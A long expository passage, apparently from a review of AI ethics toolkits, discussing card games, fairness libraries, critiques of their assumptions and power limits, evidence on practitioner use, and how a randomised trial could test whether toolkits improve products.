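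The students' ratings of their own awareness and reasoning both rose a lot. Cohen's d, a standard measure of the size of a difference, was 1.43 for awareness and 1.28 for reasoning, and researchers usually consider 0.8 large. But the students had just spent an hour discussing the consequences of a technology, so they would feel more confident about identifying them. The study had no control group and no later test. The researchers also didn't assess the quality of the solutions the students proposed, so the study doesn't show whether the students became better at designing them.

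The students had mixed opinions of the game. Many liked its structure, and some said the AI players raised concerns that a group of engineers would have missed. One wondered whether the social welfare student would be satisfied with his solution. But the students rated their human partners higher than the AI players for contribution, diversity of ideas and influence on their thinking. They found the AI players too agreeable, a serious weakness in a game that depends on disagreement.

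The AI players also drew questions away from the human players. Each student could question three AI players or two other students, so the AI players would have received about 60% of the questions if students had chosen at random. They received 80% (59 of 74). Students said that questioning a machine was less awkward because it couldn't take offence. This may help shy students practise, but members of a product team eventually have to learn to question their colleagues.

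### Can a group activity change who has power?

Like checklists, these activities work best among people acting in good faith. A company can hold an excellent session and still launch the product unchanged. Wong and colleagues similarly criticize toolkits that call for employees to feel "empowered" without giving them any power.

A game can also narrow the discussion. Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) cite earlier research suggesting that AI ethics checklists and toolkits may limit criticism to the subjects they cover and make broader concerns seem out of place. If the clinic team's deck has cards on privacy and fairness but none on jobs, an employee who brings up the receptionists' jobs may seem to be changing the subject.

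Facilitators can reduce some of the inequality between players during a game. In Seo and colleagues' game, players raise their hands in advance and the facilitator calls on them in random order, so the most confident person can't always go first. In Judgment Call, players have permission to criticise because they are playing a role. But a junior engineer who speaks freely while playing an angry patient still depends on her manager for promotion after the game ends.

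Designers of these activities also argue that a team has more influence if it does them early, while changes are still easy to make. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues add that cards and maps leave a record of the team's reasoning that members can return to later. They admit that teams with tight deadlines may find the deliberate interruptions a burden, and that people in other jobs may respond differently from the designers they studied.

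Widder and colleagues had three corporate teams and one group of activists play a game about AI ethics, then reflect on their usual discussions. They concluded that games were unlikely to change products directly, but could help people find colleagues who shared their concerns and might later act with them. This aim is more modest than making a product ethical, but more realistic for a two-hour game. An engineer who thinks a phone assistant is unsafe is in a stronger position once she learns that four colleagues agree.

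Wong and colleagues found resources for the next step, workplace organising, in only one of the 27 toolkits, Design Ethically. Organising means that employees act together, for example by signing a joint letter or forming a union, so that managers have to respond to a group instead of one person. The four colleagues and the engineer could jointly refuse to work on the launch until the company had tested the assistant with a wider range of accents. The company could still refuse, and organising carries risks, including dismissal where the law protects workers poorly.

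Even without that kind of pressure, managers who take these sessions seriously could invite someone with the authority to delay the launch and require that person to answer the group's main concerns in writing.

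## What picture of ethics do the toolkits carry?

The makers of a toolkit have to decide what counts as an ethical problem, who should deal with it and how. The toolkit's wording and activities often reveal these choices. Wong and colleagues looked for such choices in the 27-toolkit sample. Each of the three researchers read a third of the toolkits and picked out passages about values, the people affected, the work involved and the organisation where that work would happen. They then grouped the passages into themes.

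Suppose a supermarket chain is developing a program that sets its shop workers' shifts. The program predicts how busy each shop will be and changes the rota a day in advance. This saves money on quiet days, but the workers can't plan childcare or a second job.

### How makers justify their toolkits

Makers give three main reasons for using their toolkits: to prevent harm to people, to reduce risk to the organisation and to pursue business opportunities. Many also appeal to law, human rights or responsible innovation. The table gives an example of each, as quoted by Wong and colleagues.

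| Reason or authority | Toolkit | Its makers' words |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Fairlearn | Unfairness "in terms of its impact on people" |
| Risk to the organisation | Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit | "A risk management framework for governments" |
| Business opportunity | Responsible AI in Consumer Enterprise | "quick business wins" |
| Law | audit-AI | "fair standard of treatment for all protected groups" |
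| Human rights | Harms Modeling | "our company's dedication to the protection of human rights" |
| Responsible innovation | Consequence Scanning Kit | "an Agile event for Responsible Innovators" |

The first three reasons could lead the supermarket to different decisions. A team concerned with harm would ask what the rota does to workers' lives. A team managing risk would ask whether workers might sue, strike or talk to a journalist. If workers are more likely to quit without complaint, the risk to the company is small even though the harm is serious. A team looking for opportunities would improve the rota only if the company saved more on recruitment than it lost on quiet days.

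Business language can give a toolkit's users access to procedures and resources that their company already has, such as those for managing legal liability. But Wong and colleagues worry that ethics then comes second to profit, and that it becomes harder to object to a system that makes money at somebody else's expense.

Each kind of borrowed authority also has limits. The law provides definite standards, but if it doesn't require notice of shift changes, the rota can pass a legal check even if workers get none. Human rights fit well with the assessments many large companies already carry out, but a 2019 United Nations report cited by Wong and colleagues described big technology companies as operating in "an almost human rights-free zone".

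"Responsible innovation" is the vaguest of the three, because the toolkits that use this language don't explain who a company is responsible to. The supermarket's shareholders, customers and staff might each want a different rota. Wong and colleagues add that the phrase puts private companies in charge of ethics and draws attention away from regulators and the public.

Some makers also describe ethics on a global scale. Microsoft's Harms Modeling refers to "important and timeless values". Such language can remind a team that its users live in many places, but it also implies that values mean the same thing everywhere. Local conditions can change how much a decision harms people, so a late shift change is a much bigger problem in a town with no evening childcare.

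### Ethics without ethical theory

Almost none of the 27 toolkits name an ethical theory. Wong and colleagues give one exception, Design Ethically, which briefly introduces consequentialism ("results-based" ethics) and deontology ("duty-based" ethics). A consequentialist on the supermarket's team could accept late changes if the savings made food cheaper for enough customers. A deontologist could argue that the company owes its workers reasonable notice, however much the changes would save.

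Toolkits can still rely on a theory without naming it. In Harms Modeling, teams rate harms by severity and scale, which is close to consequentialism, while its human rights category is closer to deontology. People with different theories can often agree that a particular rota is unfair, so leaving theory out isn't necessarily a fault. But when they disagree, a team without words for the disagreement may think somebody has got the ratings wrong.

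### Who needs the power to act?

Wong and colleagues also looked for each toolkit's theory of change, meaning how using the toolkit is supposed to lead to a better AI system. They found several such theories, and each works only if particular people have the power to act.

Some toolkits rely on individual reflection. The Ethics Kit, from the Open Data Institute and several partners, includes "an individual exercise" for thinking about one's own work. DrivenData wants Deon to remind "developers that have influence over how data science gets done". This can work if the person reflecting also makes the decision. A data scientist at the supermarket may conclude that a day's notice is too short, but the head of operations probably sets the notice period.

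Other toolkits rely on team conversation. The Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit, for example, has activities to "elicit conversation and encourage risk evaluation as a team". The supermarket's team could change what it controls, such as how the program handles requests for time off. It would have to persuade someone more senior to change anything else, and members who disagree with their colleagues would need to feel safe saying so.

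Technical repair requires the least power, because a developer can often measure a gap between groups and retrain a model as part of an ordinary job. This may help explain why so many toolkits take this approach. But it only fixes faults in the model. If women were getting more late changes than men, the developer could even out the numbers, and everyone would still get just a day's notice.

Outside pressure depends on people who can impose consequences on an organisation that refuses their demands. For example, a union that can call a strike might make a supermarket answer questions that a single shop worker couldn't, however good the questions were. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit supports campaigners, while the Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit helps government agencies respond to pressure from the public, the media and academics.

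The first three approaches usually leave a company's business model unchanged. In its guide, integrate.ai recommends that executives "set the right incentives and arbitrate stalemates". If the supermarket wanted the program because late changes save money, the executives settling the argument would be the ones who wanted those savings. Wong and colleagues compare this with Susan Silbey's research on industrial safety, which found that companies often make individuals, typically those with the least power, responsible for preventing disasters.

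### What gets lost in the box?

Toolkit makers have to write for people and places they don't know. The media scholar Shannon Mattern examined this in her 2021 essay *Unboxing the Toolkit*. As Wong and colleagues summarise her argument, a kit's design implies a certain kind of user, a ranking of some kinds of knowledge above others and a view of how the world should be. A kit makes a complicated process easier to share, but it can remove the local details that made the process work.

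*The Participatory Development Toolkit* (Kelty, 2017) shows this with a kit unrelated to AI. In 1994, development professionals Lyra Srinivasan and Deepa Narayan created a briefcase containing 221 activity cards, 65 pictures, 11 charts and a guidebook. Development workers could use it to help people in poor communities identify their own problems and plan solutions. In one type of game, people compared pictures of dirty or violent conditions with pictures of a better future.

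Supporters of participatory development believed that every community was different, yet the kit was a standard package for use anywhere. Kelty calls a toolkit "a device for decontextualizing". Srinivasan and Narayan knew about the problem. They warned users to adapt the materials, to be ready to give up control of the kit, and not to use it merely to extract information.

These warnings assumed a skilled user. Robert Chambers, the scholar most associated with participatory development, thought development workers had to change how they saw poverty before any method would help. By 2001, critics were calling participatory development "a new tyranny". One of them, Cleaver, complained that toolboxes had turned a radical idea into "a managerial exercise".

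AI ethics toolkits may be harder to apply well, because many of their users are technical staff who haven't been trained to adapt a general method to a particular community. The supermarket's developer could follow every step of a fairness tutorial without learning that the last bus from one of the shops leaves at nine.

Wong and colleagues also criticize many toolkits for solutionism, the belief that the right tool or process can solve an ethical problem. Aequitas, for example, labels a model "fair" overall if it passes every fairness metric. They argue that the word "toolkit" itself encourages this belief, and that developers can reduce the harm an AI system might do but can't "de-bias" it.

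A toolkit can also affect what people notice. The title *Seeing Like a Toolkit* refers to James Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*, about governments that simplify local life to manage it. Wong and colleagues fear that practitioners will stop regarding anything outside a toolkit as a real ethical problem. They cite another of Silbey's findings, that organisations often ignore slow disasters such as gradual oil leaks. Organisations could just as easily miss workers losing sleep and second jobs over several months.

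These arguments come from reading toolkits. Wong and colleagues didn't watch anyone use one, so they can't show that users come to believe a finished exercise has solved the problem. Users may still recognize when a problem needs more than a toolkit.

*Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) gives more direct evidence of which concerns people in technology take seriously. Widder interviewed 75 technologists, including developers, researchers and activists. Many saw ethics work as a chore, and filling in model cards was a common example. After one engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out the steps for releasing a product, she had to do them every time.

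Widder found that ethics work gained some respect when people automated it or expressed it in numbers, but colleagues often dismissed concerns based on personal experience. At the supermarket, a chart of late changes might therefore count for more than a worker's account of losing a second job. The interviews can't show that toolkits caused this preference, which may have existed long before them. But a toolkit that produces only numbers is likely to reinforce it.

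### Access or power?

*Playing with Power Tools* (Petterson, Cheng and Chandra, 2023) analysed 17 toolkits that address equity and related aims in design. Most were about design in general, though the sample includes the UnBias Fairness Toolkit. The paper distinguishes between giving more people access to technology and giving more people the power to decide what gets made. The supermarket could improve access by translating its rota app or making it work with a screen reader. To share power, it would have to let workers help decide how much notice they get.

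Petterson and colleagues used the philosopher Nancy Fraser's three requirements for justice: redistribution of resources, recognition of marginalised cultures, and representation in decisions. They judged that justice was the main motive of 10 toolkits. None of these redistributed economic resources directly, three dealt with recognition and nine with representation. They also found that:

- 11 of the 17 closely followed design thinking, a method popularised by IDEO in which designers empathise with users, define a problem, generate ideas, build a prototype and test it.
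- 10 told designers to imagine other people's experiences.
- 5 required designers to involve the community.
- 4 required a long-term commitment.
- 3 treated community members as equal partners.

The numbers on empathy and involvement are the most worrying because designers who imagine other people's experiences are only guessing, as with the reviews in Judgment Call. One toolkit avoided this by replacing the usual empathy step with contributions from the community itself.

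Six toolkits argued that equity is good for business, and four of them came from academic sources. Petterson and colleagues suggest that academics may be wrong about what motivates people in industry. This finding also complicates the idea that companies are to blame for business language in ethics.

Fraser's requirements are a very high standard for a toolkit, since a deck of cards can't redistribute wealth. Access also matters a great deal to a blind worker who can't read the rota. But the distinction is useful, because a company can make a system easy for everyone to use without giving anyone a say in whether to have it.

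### Feminist and other alternatives

In *The ethico-politics of design toolkits*, Hollanek (2024) draws on existing reviews and concludes that most toolkits have too narrow an idea of ethics to change much. He argues that ethics can't be a box-ticking exercise for engineers and shouldn't be separated from politics. He then examines alternative toolkits influenced by feminist theory, posthumanism (which questions whether humans should be at the centre of everything) and critical design (which uses objects to raise questions rather than solve problems).

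Feminist toolkits often start with who gets to design technology. Coding Rights' *The Oracle for Transfeminist Technologies* is a card deck for imagining a future in which technology is designed by people it often excludes or targets today. Superrr Lab's *Feminist Tech Card Deck* has quotations and questions based on 12 principles, along with blank cards for users' own principles and questions. The *Intersectional AI Toolkit* is a collection of zines (small self-published magazines) and coding resources for artists, activists and engineers. It draws on ideas from queer, anti-racist, feminist and disability rights communities.

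Workers could use cards like these to imagine their own rota system, perhaps one that lets them swap shifts without asking a manager. A fairness library is unlikely to lead to that idea, because it starts with the program the supermarket already has. But the workers don't control the rota, so they would still need a union or a sympathetic manager to take up the idea.

Hollanek recommends drawing on many kinds of toolkits, from large companies' guidelines to feminist cards, and warns against overstating what any of them can do.

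### The case for toolkits

Some makers already state the limits of their toolkits. IBM writes in the documentation for AI Fairness 360 that its metrics and algorithms "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations". Google writes in the documentation for the What-If Tool that fairness has no single correct definition and that "humans, not computers, are the ones who should answer this question". Wong and colleagues point out that Google then presents its tool as a way to help people answer that question. That seems reasonable, because seeing how the definitions conflict can help someone choose between them.

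Widder calls for more "humble technical practices", meaning technical methods that make clear what they can't show. A warning about these limits is best placed next to the result, because a manager who sees a chart in a meeting may never read the documentation.

Toolkits are useful because they are portable, which is also what critics mainly object to. Kelty notes that one consultant can take a set of methods to only so many places, while a kit lets many more people use them. A small firm without an ethics team can't pay a researcher to spend months with its workers, but it may be able to adapt a general worksheet in an afternoon, with rougher results.

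Wong and colleagues also want to improve toolkits rather than get rid of them. They recommend better help with involving outsiders, as well as help with office politics, such as how to ask leaders for more time or money, find out who controls a decision, and act together with colleagues. With that help, the supermarket's data scientist might discover that regional managers also dislike the late changes and would support her.

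Toolkit makers can respond to such criticism. Wong and colleagues note that Fairlearn's guide now covers whether a measurement captures an idea such as fairness, and the danger of ignoring the social setting in which people use a system.

### Building human values into toolkits

Sadek and colleagues studied how toolkits could make better use of value sensitive design, the method behind Judgment Call. A team using this method identifies the people a technology involves, finds out what they need and value, and examines how the technology could support or damage those values.

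The researchers held four online workshops with 17 early-career AI researchers, 11 of them master's students. Participants first matched cards from Nokia's AI Design toolkit to a standard list of human values, working alone for 15 minutes and then discussing their choices until they agreed. They also brainstormed for half an hour with the Nokia toolkit and for another half hour with the AI Blindspot cards.

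The human values on the list overlapped heavily with the usual aims of responsible AI, such as fairness and transparency. The workshops also linked particular features of the toolkits to how people used them:

- Open-ended questions supported collaboration.
- Examples and case studies helped people learn.
- Suitable navigation made it easier to return to earlier steps.
- Having values built into the toolkit reduced mental effort.

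Sadek and colleagues turned these findings into six guidelines for toolkit makers. The guidelines deal with practical improvements, such as making advice easier to act on and helping people with different backgrounds build shared knowledge.

The workshops are better evidence about what makes a toolkit easy to learn from than about whether it reflects the right values. Value sensitive design depends on asking the people involved what matters to them, but the AI researchers in these workshops worked from a ready-made list. Their agreement shows that the two sets of terms are compatible, but shop workers might have named something else, such as knowing by Sunday when they will work. Two of the study's four researchers also worked for Nokia, although they removed the maker's name from the copy that participants used.

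### Which criticisms apply to every toolkit?

Only two of the main objections to AI ethics toolkits apply to all of them, though critics often write about "toolkits" in general. The table shows how broadly each objection applies.

| Criticism | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| It leaves out local context | Every toolkit, but most seriously those with fixed thresholds |
| It can hide problems that it doesn't cover | Every toolkit, though open questions and blank cards help |
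| It treats ethics as technical work | Mainly code |
| It suggests that finishing means the problem is solved | Mainly toolkits with scores, pass marks or boxes to tick |
| It replaces real people with imagined ones | Role play, personas and empathy exercises, but not a Community Jury |
| It relies on people without enough power | Most toolkits for employees, though Design Ethically has material on organising |
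| It puts business first | Any form, depending on how its makers justify it |

Makers can't avoid the first problem completely, but they can explain where a toolkit comes from and which parts users elsewhere may need to change, such as the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit's short list of privacy questions. Makers can also write for a single sector, as Julie's Bicycle did for the arts. A toolkit for shift scheduling alone could include questions about childcare and the last bus home, but it would be of little use to a bank.

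## Are toolkits used, and do they change what gets built?

Industry practitioners use AI ethics toolkits much more than they did in 2020. It is far less clear whether the toolkits lead to better AI systems, because researchers have mostly studied how easy they are to use rather than how they affect the product.

Suppose an insurance company has dozens of teams building AI systems that set prices, look for fraud and answer customers' questions. Managers give every team a fairness library, a checklist and a day of training. A year later, the managers want to know whether anyone uses these materials and whether customers get fairer treatment.

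### Toolkit use has grown since 2023

The broadest evidence about use comes from Deng and colleagues, who drew on 161 studies of industry practitioners from 2019 to August 2025. In studies before 2022, participants generally knew little about code toolkits such as Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 and the What-If Tool, and many had never heard of such tools until a researcher showed them one. In studies since 2023, many participants were already using toolkits, for example to audit their companies' products, and had adapted them to their own work.

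Other responsible AI work changed in a similar way.

| Kind of work | In earlier studies | In studies since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for unfair differences between groups | Many participants did none, and others reacted to public complaints | Many describe an established procedure |
| Explaining a model's decisions | People improvised their own methods | Some adapt explanations from programs such as LIME for particular readers |
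| Documenting data and models | Often missing or patchy | More standard, and part of some people's performance targets |
| Using a fairness checklist | Rare in daily work | Some data scientists and product managers customise one |

The evidence in the last row is weaker than it looks, because it comes from Madaio and colleagues' 13 interviews, and most of the practitioners interviewed had never used an AI ethics checklist.

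The overall increase is probably real, but these studies can't show how large it is. The earlier and later studies mostly involve different people, and some recent ones are about specialists in AI fairness, who are more likely than ordinary developers to use fairness toolkits. One researcher, Vaast, returned in 2023 to the 26 practitioners she had interviewed in 2020. They thought companies had begun to take AI ethics more seriously, but that doesn't mean the companies were using toolkits.

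Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, 28 used surveys, and 26 used workshops. Some used more than one of these methods. Researchers watched and questioned people during their normal work in only three papers, and ran controlled experiments in only two. Interviews can show why a team gave up on a toolkit, but not what share of all teams use one, and people may describe their work as more careful than it is. Only nine papers included participants from Asia. Most of the 161 papers were about models that predict or classify, so they are more useful to the insurer's fraud team than to its chatbot team.

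Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which makes several of the toolkits and would benefit from evidence that people use them. All nine have also published papers of the kind they were reviewing. But much of the review is about practitioners' complaints, including some about Microsoft's own materials.

Activity on code-sharing sites is another measure of interest. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) examines 50 fairness projects on GitHub and finds that developers engage with them in varied ways and that some are better maintained than others. These findings are useful to someone choosing a library, but public activity is a poor measure of use at work, because a developer at the insurer could download a library once and run it every week without leaving any public trace, and a student could copy the code for a class and never open it again.

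Some toolkits may have almost no users. Berman and colleagues tried to choose widely adopted tools for their sample, but found no evidence of use for seven of the 27.

### Why toolkits often don't fit the work

In more than 100 of the 161 papers, practitioners or researchers complain that responsible AI resources are too abstract for real projects. The complaint was common in 2019 and still is. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. The executives' organisations were struggling to apply guidelines from large technology companies, mainly because the guidelines didn't correspond to particular stages of development.

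Code toolkits have the opposite problem, since their instructions are precise but cover only part of the work, mostly checking a model's outputs. The insurer's fraud model might be unfair because the contractors who labelled old claims were quicker to call some customers dishonest. A fairness library would treat those labels as correct, and few tools check how people label data.

Practitioners also want toolkits for their own sectors. A hospital needs one that takes account of clinical guidelines and health privacy law. Financial firms must follow specific legal definitions of discrimination, and the law may limit which personal details they can collect, so an insurer may not have the data on customers' ethnicity that a fairness library needs.

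Different kinds of AI system need different tests too. A music service decides how often to show listeners a song, rather than whether to approve or reject it. Songs shown more often get more plays, which leads the service to recommend them even more. A developer who compared two groups of artists on a single day could miss this cycle.

Nineteen of the 161 papers propose something designed for a particular application, sector or stage, often with practitioners' help. These should fit better, but each has fewer possible users and so fewer people to maintain it.

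Better toolkits would solve only part of the problem. More than 120 of the papers report that practitioners lack the knowledge to do responsible AI work well, and more than 120 report that companies give this work less priority than building and launching products. These counts measure how often a problem comes up, not how serious it is. But a clearer manual will make little difference if the insurer's teams have neither the time nor the training to use a library properly.

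### What happened when practitioners first tried fairness libraries

Three studies from 2021 and 2022 examined how practitioners used fairness libraries when few people knew them. One, *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (Lee and Singh, 2021), compared six toolkits with what practitioners said they needed in interviews and a survey, and found several gaps. Another, *Towards Fairness in Practice* (Richardson and colleagues, 2021), had 20 practitioners use toolkits to make important decisions in a simulated scenario.

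Wesley Deng, who later led the 2026 review, watched people work with Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 for *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*. He and his colleagues asked 11 practitioners to build a model for a task about tutoring students, and to say what they were thinking as they worked. Another 56 people answered a survey. The researchers saw several kinds of misuse:

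- **Removing sensitive information.** Some participants tried to make the model fair by deleting the column for students' sex. But other columns may be closely related to sex, so the model can still treat boys and girls differently. Without the column, the team also can't measure the difference.
- **Changing the problem to suit the toolkit.** For example, a team that wants to predict students' marks might predict only whether they pass, because a library handles yes-or-no outcomes better. The model would then treat a student who just failed like one who learned almost nothing, although they need different amounts of tutoring.
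- **Copying example code.** This is a normal way to learn programming. But fairness examples contain choices about which groups and metrics to use, and a choice that suits a loan dataset may make no sense for a school.

These three studies are partly out of date, because toolkit makers have since added features and rewritten their documentation. Even before those changes, practitioners found the toolkits useful for developing fair models and learning about fairness, according to Balayn and colleagues, who reviewed this research for the study described below.

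One lasting weakness is that practitioners who want to use fairness toolkits often don't understand important differences between metrics such as disparate impact and equal opportunity. Deng and colleagues list four studies that found this, the latest from 2025. A developer who thinks the two metrics are interchangeable could report either one, even though they gave very different results for the bank's loan model.

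### Does a toolkit make people think differently?

To find out what toolkits change, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023, *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*) gave 30 practitioners a model to develop and interviewed them about how they would do it. Eleven had already used Fairlearn and nine had used AI Fairness 360. The other ten did one task, took a tutorial on one of the toolkits and then did a second task. This let the researchers compare people before and after the tutorial, and people with and without toolkit experience.

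The toolkits made participants more aware of fairness metrics and mitigation algorithms and more likely to use them. They had no effect on how much participants thought about other questions of harm, such as whether the model should exist, whether its data invaded people's privacy or how employers treated the workers who labelled the data. At the insurer, a toolkit like this might lead the fraud team to compare error rates between groups, but not to ask whether it should be reading customers' social media posts.

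Wong and colleagues fear that practitioners will stop noticing problems that a toolkit leaves out. Balayn and colleagues didn't find that toolkits made people less concerned about other harms, or that toolkits broadened their concerns. They did find that toolkits could encourage a "checkbox culture", in which people apply the methods without thinking about their limits. Many participants ran every metric in the toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair, which is easy when a library has dozens to choose from.

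The comparisons have some weaknesses. Balayn and colleagues recruited some participants through the toolkits' own chat channels, and people who had already learned a toolkit were probably more interested in fairness to begin with. Those who took the tutorial were doing their second task of the day and had just spent time hearing about fairness, so any good lesson on the subject might have had the same effect. The researchers also found that people's training, backgrounds and employers' incentives strongly influenced how they used a toolkit.

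### Can one score settle the trade-off?

In *Practitioners and Bias in Machine Learning*, Cinca, Costanza and Musolesi (2025) gave 22 practitioners with little experience of bias a take-home task and exercises, then interviewed them. Mitigation methods helped the participants identify bias in two datasets, but they couldn't remove it completely. They also struggled to choose metrics that suited the context and to balance fairness against a model's performance. They sometimes relied on their own views instead of the numbers, which can be reasonable because someone has to decide which kind of unfairness matters.

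To make the balance easier, Cinca and colleagues suggest combining accuracy and bias in one score, using a harmonic mean:

score = 2 × accuracy × fairness ÷ (accuracy + fairness)

A harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so a team can't get a good score by ignoring fairness. The score also depends on how the team measures fairness. The bank's loan model was right about 166 of its 200 applicants, an accuracy of 0.83. If the bank used its ratio of approval rates, 0.60, as its measure of fairness, the combined score would be about 0.70.

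If the bank used the careless fix from the same example and approved 20 of group B's rejected applicants at random, the ratio would rise to 1.0 and accuracy would fall to about 0.76, giving a score of about 0.87. The model would appear much better, although most of the 20 new borrowers would default. A single score can help a team compare many versions of a model quickly, but the team still has to check what happened to the people affected.

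Tools that explain models can also mislead people. Deng and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, in which data scientists trusted charts they didn't fully understand and came up with reasons for a model's suspicious behaviour. At the insurer, a chart might show a jump in predicted risk for customers aged exactly 40. A data scientist might attribute the jump to midlife crises, when the real reason is that someone entered 40 for every customer whose age was missing.

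### Usability and effectiveness

These studies help toolkit makers see where users get stuck. The insurer's managers also need to know whether the finished products are better. Berman and colleagues separate three ideas that people often confuse when they say a toolkit "works". The table applies these ideas to the insurer's fairness library.

| Idea | What it means | How the insurer could check |
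|---|---|---|
| Usability | The intended users can use the toolkit easily | Watch developers run a fairness check |
| Efficacy | The toolkit can produce the desired result under ideal conditions | Give developers time and expert help in a trial, then test their models |
| Effectiveness | Using the toolkit in a particular setting causes the desired change | Compare real products from similar teams with and without it |

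A toolkit can be usable and still ineffective. A developer might use one to find a gap between groups in ten minutes and show it to her manager, who launches the product anyway. A toolkit could also be effective but unpleasant to use, such as a review that delays a launch until the team has talked to customers.

Making a toolkit easier to use can make it less effective. One evaluation examined by Berman and colleagues compared an automated tool with an interactive one. It noted that automation saves time but may leave users with a poorer understanding, because they explore less. Makers also try to fit their toolkits into practitioners' existing routines, but many toolkits exist because those routines aren't good enough. If the insurer's teams never talk to customers, a toolkit that fits their existing routine won't change that.

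Usability still matters, because nobody benefits from a toolkit that people abandon after five minutes. A study with ten developers is an inexpensive way to fix that kind of problem, but a good usability result should only be the start of an evaluation.

### Few evaluations look at effectiveness

Berman and colleagues studied how makers and researchers evaluate responsible AI tools. In late 2022 they found 243 tools, removed 98 that were unsuitable and chose 27 of the remaining 145 for variety. They then read 37 publications that discussed evaluations of those 27 tools.

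Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness, and two of those didn't test it. One argued that a workshop guide would affect society by helping people explore ethical questions, and the other pointed out that usability measures only partly capture a project's success. The remaining two studied "initial effectiveness", one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops.

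Most of the evaluations were small and took place outside normal work. Researchers often recruited people they knew, students, or employees of their own company, and some gave each participant a tool to use alone. Many used public datasets, including one from the 1994 US census. These choices are sensible for a usability study, since researchers can share the data and finish in an afternoon, but they leave out much of what determines whether a toolkit has any effect. In one study, participants reviewed a colleague's analysis as the decision-maker for an imaginary team, so they didn't have to persuade a manager to delay a launch.

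The search may have missed tests that companies ran privately, and evaluations published since 2022 may be better. Four out of 37 also isn't an estimate for the whole field. But buyers and regulators can only use published evidence, and for most of these tools the search found none about effectiveness.

Kuehnert and colleagues give a more encouraging figure, but by a much lower standard. They found that the makers of 82 of 226 tools (36.3%) reported some kind of validation for usability or effectiveness. The count included pilots in real organisations, but also tests of whether code ran properly and hypothetical case studies, so the insurer could validate a checklist by describing how an imaginary team might use it.

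Kuehnert and colleagues count Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist as validated, although the practitioners who helped develop it had only commented on drafts. They report how closely two researchers agreed when sorting tools by role and stage, but not when judging validation, so it is hard to know how consistently they applied the label. The 36.3% is best read as the share of tools with some published sign of testing, and the share with good evidence of effectiveness must be much smaller.

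Some newer trials tested more than ease of use. In the tests of Farsight and AI LEGO, researchers measured how well people identified possible harms. Identifying harms is a necessary step towards preventing them, but a team can do it without fixing any. A few designers who tried the AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit changed their designs, but these were exercises and nobody built the products.

### When following a toolkit makes things worse

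Wider use of a toolkit is only good if its advice is sound. *Risky Analysis* (2023), by the World Privacy Forum, a US nonprofit, reviewed 18 tools that governments and international bodies were using or promoting to put AI principles into practice. More than a third mentioned, recommended or included at least one method that the reviewers considered faulty. The methods were LIME, a similar program called SHAP, and automated versions of the four-fifths rule.

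"Faulty" is a strong word for methods that can give a developer useful clues about a model, but an official recommendation may lead people to treat those clues as proof. If a regulator's guide suggested the four-fifths rule for insurance prices, an insurer could apply the rule carefully, pass and stop looking for problems. In a survey, that team would count as a successful user of the guide.

### What would a fair test look like?

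To find out whether its materials work, the insurer could run a randomised experiment, as medical researchers do with new treatments. It would need to plan the test before giving anyone the toolkit:

1. Pair up teams that build similar products and have similar experience. Toss a coin to decide which team in each pair gets the toolkit.
2. Give the other team the same amount of time to work on fairness in its usual way. Otherwise, the experiment might only show that an extra day spent on fairness helps.
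3. Choose the outcomes in advance, such as serious problems in the finished product, changes to its design and decisions to cancel it.
4. Have outside experts and customers judge the products without knowing which teams had the toolkit. Someone would have to remove any mention of it from the documents they read.
5. Check the products again several months after launch, including customers' complaints.

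The judges shouldn't rely only on metrics from the toolkit. If a toolkit helps developers equalise approval rates and the judges measure those rates, the toolkit will probably look successful even if customers are no better off. The judges could also examine individual decisions and talk to customers who were refused a policy.

The main comparison should include every team that received the toolkit, even those that never opened it. If 90 teams receive the toolkit and only 30 use it properly, those 30 may already have been the most careful, so comparing only them with teams that didn't receive it could make the toolkit look better than it is. Including all 90 shows the effect of handing out the toolkit, which is what managers have to decide whether to do.

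The insurer could also test whether support from leaders matters. A senior manager would promise half of the teams with the toolkit, and half of those without it, a written answer to every serious concern. If the toolkit helped only the teams given that promise, the insurer would learn that handing out the materials isn't enough.

### Why is it hard to run one?

A fair test needs many teams. Suppose half of the insurer's products normally have a serious fairness problem, and the managers hope the toolkit will reduce this to 30%. A standard formula gives the approximate number of teams needed in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of products with a problem:

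teams per group ≈ 7.8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.8 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none and 80% chance of detecting a real one. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.3, the insurer would need about 90 teams in each group. To detect a smaller improvement, from 50% to 40%, it would need about 380 in each. Few companies have that many teams doing comparable work, so several would have to cooperate. Pairing similar teams, or grading each product on a detailed scale instead of yes or no, could reduce the number somewhat.

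Success is also hard to define. Experts disagree, for example, about whether insurance prices should be the same for groups with different risks. And if a checklist persuades a team to cancel a bad idea, that may be the best result in the experiment, but a comparison of finished products would miss it.

Teams don't stay separate either, because a developer with the toolkit may tell a friend on another team about it or change teams halfway through. Berman and colleagues point out that toolkits and working methods also keep changing, whereas most experiments rely on the thing being tested staying the same. If the library gets a major update in month six, the insurer will have tested a mixture of two toolkits.

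Companies also have reasons to avoid such a test. An independent judge might find illegal discrimination in a product already on sale, and a toolkit's maker might learn that years of work had made no difference. Outside researchers usually can't run the test because they need the company's permission to see its products and staff.

These problems are serious, but other fields deal with similar ones. Berman and colleagues compare toolkits with new teaching methods, which education researchers test in experiments even though pupils change classes, governments change the curriculum and teachers go on strike. The US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse reviews the quality of the evidence from this research. A similar body could review the evidence on AI ethics toolkits, so that each company didn't have to judge it alone.

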